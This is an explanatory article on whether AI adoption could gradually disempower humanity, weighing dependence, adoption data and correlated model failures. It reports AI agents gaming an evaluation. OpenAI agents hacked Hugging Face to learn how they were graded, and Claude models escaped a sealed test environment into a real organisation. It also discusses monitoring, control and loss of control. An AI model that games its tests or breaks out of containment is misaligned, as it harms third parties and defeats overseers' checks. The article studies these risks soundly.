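# Does the spread of AI systems endanger humanity? The argument from dependence and loss of control, and the case against it

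## What the worry is, and the terms it needs

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future without any artificial intelligence (AI) system ever seizing power. People would hand over one task after another, come to depend on the systems that perform them, and eventually be unable to steer those systems or do without them. The hypothesis belongs to the study of existential risk, which concerns events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most earlier work on AI in that field dealt with deliberate misuse or with a sudden loss of control to very capable machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control gradually instead.

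An imagined tax office shows how this could go. The office has a backlog of letters and too few clerks, so it buys an AI system that sorts the post and drafts replies, and waiting times fall from weeks to hours. A year later another system starts checking returns, because it finds more errors than the clerks and treats similar cases alike. Next the office lets the software request missing documents, correct returns and issue assessments, with an official approving each one. The official approves several hundred a day and hardly ever finds a mistake, so the office replaces approval with spot checks. Experienced auditors retire, and the office trains no successors because there is no work left for them to learn on. When parliament changes the tax code, the ministry has the software draft the new procedures too, because nobody still knows how the old ones fit together.

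Each of these steps had a good reason behind it. Kulveit and colleagues list the attractions for a state: AI systems process more information than officials can, apply a policy more consistently, may cost less in the long run and, as long as someone controls them, cannot be bribed. After ten years, the director can still legally overrule any assessment or switch the whole system off. But she cannot tell whether an assessment is right without asking another AI system, and switching off would sharply reduce the state's revenue within weeks. She has kept *formal authority*, the legal or nominal right to decide, stop or replace a system, but lost *effective control*, the practical ability to notice what a system does, judge it, stop it and replace it without intolerable harm.

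*Dependence* is how much people would lose, and for how long, if they had to give up a system at short notice. *Deskilling* is the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the work. Deskilling increases dependence. For example, an office without auditors needs years to train new ones.

A country can survive one such office by recruiting auditors abroad, adopting a neighbour's procedures or borrowing money to get through a bad year. The argument concerns a world in which hospitals, banks, courts, armies and power companies have all become as dependent on AI as that office, at about the same time.

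### The argument in five premises

Put together from the writers who defend it, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems will spread into most of the work by which societies run.
2. As they spread, hazards accumulate and people come to depend on them.
3. Dependence weakens human control, and institutions that need people less serve them less.
4. Competition keeps people from stopping or turning back.
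5. The lasting loss would be a catastrophe for humanity.

Premise 1 is a forecast about adoption. It requires only that AI systems become good and cheap enough for offices and firms to prefer them, not that a machine outdo the best human at everything. Kulveit and colleagues have a wide range of work in mind, from economic labour and decision-making to art and even companionship.

The hazards in premise 2 include undetected errors, openings for attackers, and *common-cause failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account of AI risk builds on this. In that account, lesser harms pile up and weaken a society until some shock brings it down. The claim about dependence is separate, because a system that never failed would create no such hazards, yet people might depend on it even more.

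Premise 3 also contains two claims. The first extends the director's predicament across society. The second is Kulveit and colleagues' view that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and would lose that reason if machines supplied both.

Premise 4 explains why people would not simply stop relying on AI. A ministry that insisted on human auditors would spend more than neighbouring countries do to collect the same tax, and a company that kept people in every decision would lose business to a faster rival. Each may see the danger and still find that holding back alone would put it at a disadvantage without making it any safer.

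Premise 5 adds a value judgment to the earlier predictions. The judgment is that a lasting loss of influence would be among the worst things that could happen to humanity, even if people went on living in comfort. The premise also rests on the assumption that the loss would last.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If premise 3 were false, people would depend on AI much as they depend on electricity, heavily but without losing command of it. If only premise 4 were false, people would rely on AI too much for a time, with harmful results, and then correct the mistake. Evidence for one premise does little to support the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about every supposed route to such a disaster, arguing that each transition needs its own argument. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier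 ones were true, would give all five together a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so one can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion more likely false than true.

### Agents, deployment and alignment

The software in the tax office began as an aid for drafting letters and became an *AI agent*, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, rather than only answering questions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, adds that an agent works with little to no human oversight. So does the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, a research agenda that came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials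 in Singapore. That addition is awkward for the argument from dependence, because premise 3 is about how much oversight remains and whether it works. The tax office's software was already an agent when an official still approved every assessment. The Singapore glossary also mentions that agents may delegate tasks to other agents, which makes it even harder for a person to follow who decided what.

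*Deployment* means putting an AI system to work outside the laboratory, or on a laboratory's own real tasks, which customers never see. AI developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, and Casper and colleagues warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify such an arrangement. The director's predicament could therefore arise inside the companies that build the systems.

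The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *alignment* as the propensity of an AI model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly to include institutions, so that an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it does what the people it serves want. They claim only that present institutions are aligned to some degree and that people could lose this alignment, not that these institutions are just or satisfy everybody.

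The argument needs the wide sense. Every AI system in the tax office may do exactly what its instructions require, writing polite letters and making assessments that follow the code. The office as a whole can still drift away from what taxpayers would want, because nobody is left who could notice the drift and correct it. Better methods of aligning individual AI systems would not by themselves solve that problem, and Kulveit and colleagues say the same about their own scenario.

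### Disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues call people *disempowered* when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. *Gradual disempowerment* is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without a planned seizure of power by AI. It comes in two degrees. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence. For example, refunds arrive on time and public services improve, but elections change little about how the country works. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs, even if economic statistics make the country look rich.

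*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, also uses "disempowerment" in a smaller sense, for the "situational" disempowerment of individual users. This can contribute to the larger process. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants, which may win because they are faster or more capable. If the teams' output systematically departs from the values that people working without AI would have expressed, important work may drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

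An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. This usage goes back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. It sets a high bar. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction, and a collapse from which societies recovered after centuries would not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that would meet the definition:

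- Human extinction, in which no living human remains.
- Irreversible collapse, in which people survive but have lost for good the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course and have no realistic means of ever restoring it.

Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence and cannot regain it. It doesn't include everyday delegation of decisions that people can take back, or a loss of control that eventually ends, however long it lasts. People have meaningful influence if they can, through their institutions, challenge decisions, change objectives and revise the arrangements under which the machines work, even if nobody watches every action of every machine.

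Sienicki and Sienicki also split up the total probability of an existential outcome in a way that shows where this worry belongs. Let *E* be any of the three outcomes and *C* a civilisation-wide disaster in which AI plays a causal part. Let *Q* be the probability that humanity, once *C* has happened, still avoids all three. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

The first term covers disasters from which humanity does not recover. It usually includes extinction scenarios, and it also includes Kasirzadeh's scenario, which ends in a collapse. The last term covers existential outcomes that occur without such a disaster. An example would be a world where tax offices run smoothly but nobody can control them any longer. Anyone who estimates AI risk from disasters alone implicitly sets the last term to zero.

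### How it differs from takeover, misuse, job loss and power grabs

In a *sudden takeover*, AI systems seize power over a short period, by force or deception. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists many writers who have described some version of this, including Yudkowsky (2008), Bostrom (2014) and Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such a loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. It calls this "active" loss of control and distinguishes it from a "passive" kind, in which broad adoption undermines control because people rely too much on AI for decisions and other important functions. The argument from dependence is about the passive kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people can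 lose control without any AI gaining it, as the director of the tax office did.

The two can still be connected, because gradual spread may give a badly aligned system an opening that it would otherwise have had to create for itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the danger of a setting depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels an AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do, such as starting a payment or running code. An agent that issues a whole country's tax assessments scores high on all three.

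*Deliberate misuse* requires someone who intends harm, such as a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank or a group that wants help with a biological weapon. No one in the tax office intends harm. But dependence makes misuse more dangerous, because an attacker who corrupts one widely used system reaches every office that relies on it. A disaster may in turn speed up disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. After a crippling attack, for instance, a government might hurriedly hand its defences to AI systems and never take them back.

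Job loss is a separate matter. Economists disagree about how much work AI will displace, and a society could in principle compensate people who lose their jobs while keeping full command of its institutions. Conversely, the tax office could go through its whole transformation without dismissing anyone, as auditors retire or move to posts in which they approve what the software has done. Job loss becomes relevant to the argument when it deprives people of leverage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models one such path, in which generally capable AI systems displace human labour and people then lose their autonomy and the means to pay for basic necessities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds a political step, in which people who lose economic leverage also lose influence over governments that increasingly favour AI-driven productivity over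 human welfare.

The remaining fear is that a few people will seize power through AI. Humans would then keep control, but it would belong to the wrong people, such as a ruler, a general or the owner of a company. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in a small group, but they ask readers also to consider that a great deal of power might pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general, leaving no one in charge. The two dangers may overlap in practice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a loop in which the owners of AI turn economic power into political power. A largely automated administration would also suit someone trying to seize power, because AI systems under firm control do not refuse orders on grounds of conscience, as human officials sometimes do.

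Critics of the argument reject different premises. Some expect AI to spread less far than premise 1 supposes. Others think premises 2 and 3 describe only the ordinary dependence that comes with any useful technology, or deny premise 5 because a prosperous humanity with less say would not have suffered a catastrophe. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly disputes premise 4, objecting that the gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance and open conflict. He also doubts the worldwide scope of premise 1, because he expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

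## How far and how fast AI systems are spreading

The number of users is the least informative measure of AI's spread for premise 1, which is about the work by which societies run. People who say that AI is already everywhere usually quote this number, which is easy to find. In the tax office, the changes that mattered were in how many tasks the software did and how many assessments went out unchecked. The number of agents running also matters, since an agent can act while no user is present. These quantities can change independently. An AI system could have a billion weekly users who delegate no decisions to it, and a ministry could delegate a million decisions a year without adding a user.

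### Users and agents

OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that its chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) lists the company's earlier figures for weekly users: 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The number doubled three times in under two years, then grew by about half over the next 14 months.

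OpenAI counts these users itself, and it has switched between measures. In June 2026 it was still reporting monthly users, and claimed one billion of them. A weekly user may consult ChatGPT all day or ask it for a single recipe. The number of paying customers, about one in twelve users, is a better sign of steady use, although it includes seats that employers buy for their staff.

OpenAI now offers agents as well. In September 2026 it introduced *dots*, personal agents that run all the time and act without waiting for a prompt, at first only on its Pro plan and some business plans. By December anyone on the $20-a-month plan could have one. A dot watches the user's email and calendar for changes, browses the web on its own cloud computer and, with permission, signs in to the user's accounts. It can also make purchases, but the user must confirm every payment. In ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces,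 dots are on by default. This availability doesn't show how many of the 100 million paying customers use a dot for real work.

Even an exact count of agents would not show how much people depend on AI. During an evaluation in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount the incident in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). OpenAI had started all of these agents for its own test, and starting ten times as many would have raised the world's agent count without making any hospital or bank more dependent on AI.

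### Tasks

Most evidence on tasks comes from surveys of firms. The United States Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share saying yes stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI "in any business function", so a firm that uses AI only to draft emails could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

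A Federal Reserve note (2026) implies that around 9 per cent of firms used AI in mid-2025, under the old wording of the question. Figures from within the next half-year are about twice as high, but part of that increase comes from the new question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts growth before the change at 68 per cent for the year to September 2025.

Estimates of how far AI has spread also depend on whether they count firms or the people who work in them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, separates the two, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives newer figures by sector.

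| Who is counted | When | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| All firms, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 50–60% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
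| All firms | 3 May 2026 | 19.8% | Digital Watch |
| Information | 3 May 2026 | 39.7% | Digital Watch |
| Finance and insurance | 3 May 2026 | 33.9% | Digital Watch |
| Retail | 3 May 2026 | about 14% | Digital Watch |

The share of firms using AI rises from 18 to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment, because a plain average counts a corner shop as much as a bank. Individuals report even more use, perhaps because some of them use chatbots that their employers have never formally adopted. Firms had expected the unweighted share to reach 22 per cent within six months. By early May it was just below 20 per cent, and use had risen since December only among firms with at least 20 employees. According to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI in August 2026.

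Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. The Census Bureau now distinguishes 15 functions, and 57 per cent of adopters use AI in three or fewer of them. If 18 per cent of firms use AI, about 8 per cent use it in more than three functions. These figures do not measure how much of the work in each function AI does, because a firm that tries it once a week and a firm that has handed over a whole department to it both count as users.

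In August 2024, an estimated 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Although these figures are more than two years out of date, the gap between them is a good reason not to treat the share of people who use AI as the share of work done with it.

### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Kapoor used that estimate in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Electricity and the internet are also normal in this sense, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

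They start by dividing progress into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process by which use spreads, which may require new norms, laws and kinds of organisation. News about AI is mostly about invention, but they think benefits and harms depend mostly on the later stages, and that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed.

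Electricity is their main example. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains had still not appeared in productivity statistics, and factory owners found that electric power alone saved them little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also required changing how they organised, hired and trained workers. The tax office, too, bought its software quickly and spent years reorganising around it.

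*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research institute Epoch AI, takes the opposite view, that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. It points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this comparison proves little, because a chatbot, unlike a social network, is useful before one's friends have joined. They add that ChatGPT had apparently only reached 200 million users a year later, so growth slowed once curious people had tried it. Later figures do not support this very well, since weekly use then doubled twice more.

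AI capabilities can be deployed faster than they diffuse. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but it diffuses only as people start using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

Then, in 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an automatic switch that chose the model for the user, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. This complicates both sides' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as a success for patient product design, which their framework emphasises. But users did not have to learn a new habit or make a decision. If companies can move people past a stage of adoption by changing a default, past limits on the speed of adoption are a poorer guide to future ones. Dots that are on by default in a company's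 workspace may have a similar effect, or employees may ignore them.

### Decisions and high stakes

Decisions made without human review are the hardest to count, because even where a rule requires someone to approve each decision, that person may not read it. Narayanan and Kapoor look at fields where errors have serious consequences and find that modern AI enters them slowly. They listed about 50 uses of *predictive optimization*, in which an institution makes decisions about people based on software's predictions of how they will behave or fare, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

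Safety is a large part of their explanation. It is hard to foresee everything that may go wrong when a complex model is used outside tests. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool had partly learned to predict sepsis from its treatment, because one of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

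Developers also learn more slowly where mistakes can hurt people. The chess program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but that took over two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further delays. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also not written down, so an AI system cannot simply read it.

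Figures from medicine fit this account. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. A doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability and professional codes to keep it that way.

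Slow uptake of modern AI does not establish that people are still reviewing the decisions that matter. The 50 listed uses have spread widely, and a welfare office can defer to an old formula as uncritically as to a new neural network, although the formula is easier to inspect. Hospitals were using Epic's tool before its weakness became plain.

### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring a person to approve every action of an AI system. They think such a rule removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the organisation loses out to a less careful rival. Something close to the first outcome happened to the official who approved several hundred assessments a day.

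Narayanan and Kapoor propose ways to control AI systems without having people review most of their actions. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can stop it at a set limit. Stock exchanges added circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Engineers can give a system access only to what its task requires and make its actions reversible. On this view, more and more human work would consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does so. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to push firms to adopt such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

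The tax office's spot checks were a form of audit, but its director still lost effective control because the office lacked new auditors. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, organisations will pay for people who can check the machines, because errors will cost them more. That incentive weakens if the errors are rare or fall on people outside the organisation. They acknowledge the general problem when they say that races to the bottom in safety have been common across industries, and they rely on regulation to make companies bear the costs.

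They favour policies that build *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, over *nonproliferation*, which restricts who can have powerful AI. They doubt that anyone could enforce nonproliferation, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also think it would make things worse. If only a few companies may supply models, many applications will depend on the same one, and a single flaw will expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders of premise 2 also worry about this kind of common-cause failure. The proposed remedies include stronger defences in critical infrastructure, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and several regulators instead of one. They also favour open models, though they concede that these could make a "superintelligent" AI harder to control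 if one ever exists.

They compare their worries about inequality, concentrated power and declining democracy with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. They consider such gradual harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

### What the authors have changed since

The 2025 guide gives a shorter version of the thesis, in which a long causal chain runs from better AI to effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on what AI can do lie in institutions and laws, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. According to a footnote, the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI comes to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through such self-improvement. He and Kapoor do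 not think that discontinuity has arrived. Their August 2026 essay, included in the list of their work, *At a glance*, argues from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

Their concessions concern safety more than economics. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, grants that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of adoption that organisations do. They think restrictions on AI could gain a few months at most, which makes resilience urgent. But they also acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for being good at these.

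After the attack on Hugging Face they went further, writing that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, before a model reaches the public, and had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated *jaggedness*, the unevenness with which AI improves, and so had not foreseen how fast AI could advance in a field such as cybersecurity. They believe one of their main expectations has been confirmed, that misbehaving agents would be discovered while still too incompetent to hide their traces or do serious harm. They now call for urgent investment in control and for companies to be liable when their agents cause damage.

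Slow diffusion offers little protection against an attack by agents under test, because such an attack can happen even if few firms use AI. It does slow dependence, because people cannot depend on a system they have not adopted. The revisions weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's general optimism about control without overturning their view of how quickly premise 1 would come true.

Narayanan has begun to argue about the direction of AI as well as its speed. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan reject the idea that AI must develop towards doing everything people do. They want researchers to build systems for teams of people and machines, and they report that a small but growing number of businesses are interested in this approach after disappointing attempts at full automation. They admit that theirs is still a minority position and that economic incentives favour automation. If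 their programme succeeded, AI could be in almost every office while people kept doing much of the thinking. Premise 1 would then be true but would give much less support to the rest of the argument.

### Whether slow adoption refutes the worry

Consumer chat has spread fast. Programming is the other likely case of fast adoption, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account it should be, because programmers can run code at once and see whether it works. The information sector, which includes software publishers, uses AI at twice the national rate. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged the effect on real software engineering to be modest, and in June 2026 they argued in another essay that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. But programmers could keep their jobs and still depend on AI, if they could not work well without it.

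Firm-wide use of AI has spread slowly, and so, as far as the evidence goes, has the use of modern AI for medical and official decisions. The surveys contradict the claim that AI already does most of society's work. But the Census Bureau surveys businesses, so its sample would not include the tax office, courts or armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. Use is also heaviest in very large firms, including financial ones, that many other people rely on. Average use across all firms can therefore be low even if use is heavy in a few places where a failure would affect many people.

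*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people's wish that it were true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. A better objection is that premise 1 gives no date, so slow adoption is compatible with it. Electricity also spread slowly, and hardly any institution could now do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and decline to predict what lies beyond the world they describe. They therefore disagree with the argument from dependence much more about control than about how far AI will eventually spread.

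Delay still has value because if adoption takes 30 years instead of five, a parliament has time to see a badly run tax office fail, change the law and require other tax offices to keep their auditors. But it would have to notice the problem and act, and the authors' own remarks about companies and governments in 2026 give some reason to doubt that it would. Premise 1 would be doubtful if, ten years from now, most firms that use AI still used it in three functions or fewer and doctors still asked it only for a second opinion. A further rise in ChatGPT's weekly users would be very weak evidence either way.

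## Whether more AI systems mean more risk

People often defend the first part of Premise 2, which concerns hazards, with an argument from numbers. Even if a single AI system rarely does serious damage, enough of them will eventually do some. The argument is sound, but it establishes only that something will go wrong somewhere, which is much less than a danger to humanity.

### The arithmetic of many systems

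Suppose that every system has the same probability *p* of causing a serious failure in a given year. Suppose also that the systems fail independently, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. One system gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* systems do so with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

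P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a million and there are a million systems, the probability of at least one failure in a year is about 63 per cent. For small *p*, this probability depends almost entirely on *pN*, the expected number of failures a year, because the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−*pN*). If engineers make each system ten times safer while the number of systems grows tenfold, *pN* is still one and the probability is still 63 per cent. If they make each system only twice as safe while the number grows tenfold, *pN* rises to five and the probability exceeds 99 per cent. Adding systems therefore raises the chance of a failure only when their number grows faster than their safety improves.

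The formula can be applied to figures published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broken into a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). At that rate, about one incident in 47,000 runs, the chance of at least one incident would be 2 per cent in 1,000 runs and 88 per cent in 100,000.

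But these runs don't fit the formula well, because they were not independent. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the environment and misconfigured it, which let the models onto the internet. OpenAI's models reached the internet the same way when Irregular tested them. One firm's mistake exposed two rival companies, and correcting it would protect both.

### Many small failures and one large one

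Irregular's mistake led to a common-cause failure. Such failures change the risk calculation. Suppose a million systems share a single flaw, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that something triggers it in all of them.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
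| Chance that all million fail | effectively zero | 1 in a million |

The average number of failures is the same in both columns, but a year with ten independent failures is less likely than a year in which the shared flaw disables all million systems.

When AI systems fail independently, most institutions keep working, so a tax office whose software goes wrong can get help from outside. That would be true even with a thousand such failures a year, though they would be expensive and would hurt the people affected. A common-cause failure also disables the institutions that could have helped. The neighbouring country's tax office may run on the same model, and so may the bank that would have lent the government money to get through the year. A thousand offices failing at once can therefore do far more harm than a thousand failing separately over a decade.

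Even a common-cause failure would not be an existential catastrophe unless it also destroyed the means of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that aircraft, industrial plants and computer networks can all fail, and that this does not make them threats to humanity's survival. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, so many could adapt even to a worldwide financial or communications breakdown.

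Past incidents are a poor guide to this danger, because a rare shared flaw would probably not show up even in decades of careful statistics. Suppose that a million systems fail independently as before, but also share a flaw that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of making them all fail. The shared flaw raises the chance of at least one failure in a year by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But it raises the expected number of failures from one a year to about 101, nearly all of them in the rare year when every system fails together.

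### Whether different models share flaws

Using several models instead of one is an obvious precaution, but how much it helps depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose half of all tax offices used one model and half used another, and each model had a one-in-10,000 chance of a disabling failure in a year. Both would fail in the same year once in 100 million years on average if their failures were independent, but once in 10,000 years if the second model always had the same flaws as the first.

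In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions that hundreds of models had answered for public rankings. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. On Stanford University's Helm ranking, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a ranking hosted by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and about 13 per cent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong,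 although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. According to the regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share wrong answers over 13 percentage points more often than two average models do. Coming from the same company adds only about two points.

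Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who sit an exam also fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The measure also covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often two models miss the same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

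similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. For example, two such models, each right 90 per cent of the time, will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. A similarity of zero means two models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a positive value means their mistakes overlap more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

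This makes it harder to use one AI system to check another, as the director of the tax office had to. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. One grader marked 71 per cent of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67 per cent of those from a competitor's model, although the competitor's model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41 per cent). Graders favoured models that resembled them even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. An AI system that checks another may therefore approve errors it would have made itself.

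Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and multiple-choice questions are not much like office work. Two studies from 2026 use other kinds of evidence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) concerns an old safety technique in which several separately written programs do the same job, so that the majority result can override one program's error. Programs by different models often failed on the same inputs, especially unusual ones, and rewording the request made almost no difference. Some pairs of models shared far fewer failures than others.

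Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell which pairs of models fail differently. They compared the raw outputs of 38 models using a data-compression method, which can detect regularities that a comparison of meaning misses. Across ten families of tests, pairs whose outputs differed more by this measure shared fewer failures, and neither meaning nor capability explained the relationship. If the finding holds up, a government could use the measure to choose models that fail differently, instead of assuming that models with different brand names do.

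### What uniform decisions cost

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. Kim and colleagues simulated it in a job market where each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms judged independently, an applicant would have about a 0.3 per cent chance (0.75 to the 20th power) of being rejected by all of them. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If every firm used the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

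Uniformity also had advantages. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. The people who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers. Firms hired the best people when they used the newest models. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Each firm therefore has good reason to use much the same models as its competitors, even though everyone bears the risk of a shared failure.

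### Failures that spread

A third possibility is that failures pass from one system to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can go wrong. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete, as in a market, may collude. None of these requires a defect in any single agent. Two agents that do what their owners want can still end up in a damaging conflict if the owners' interests clash.

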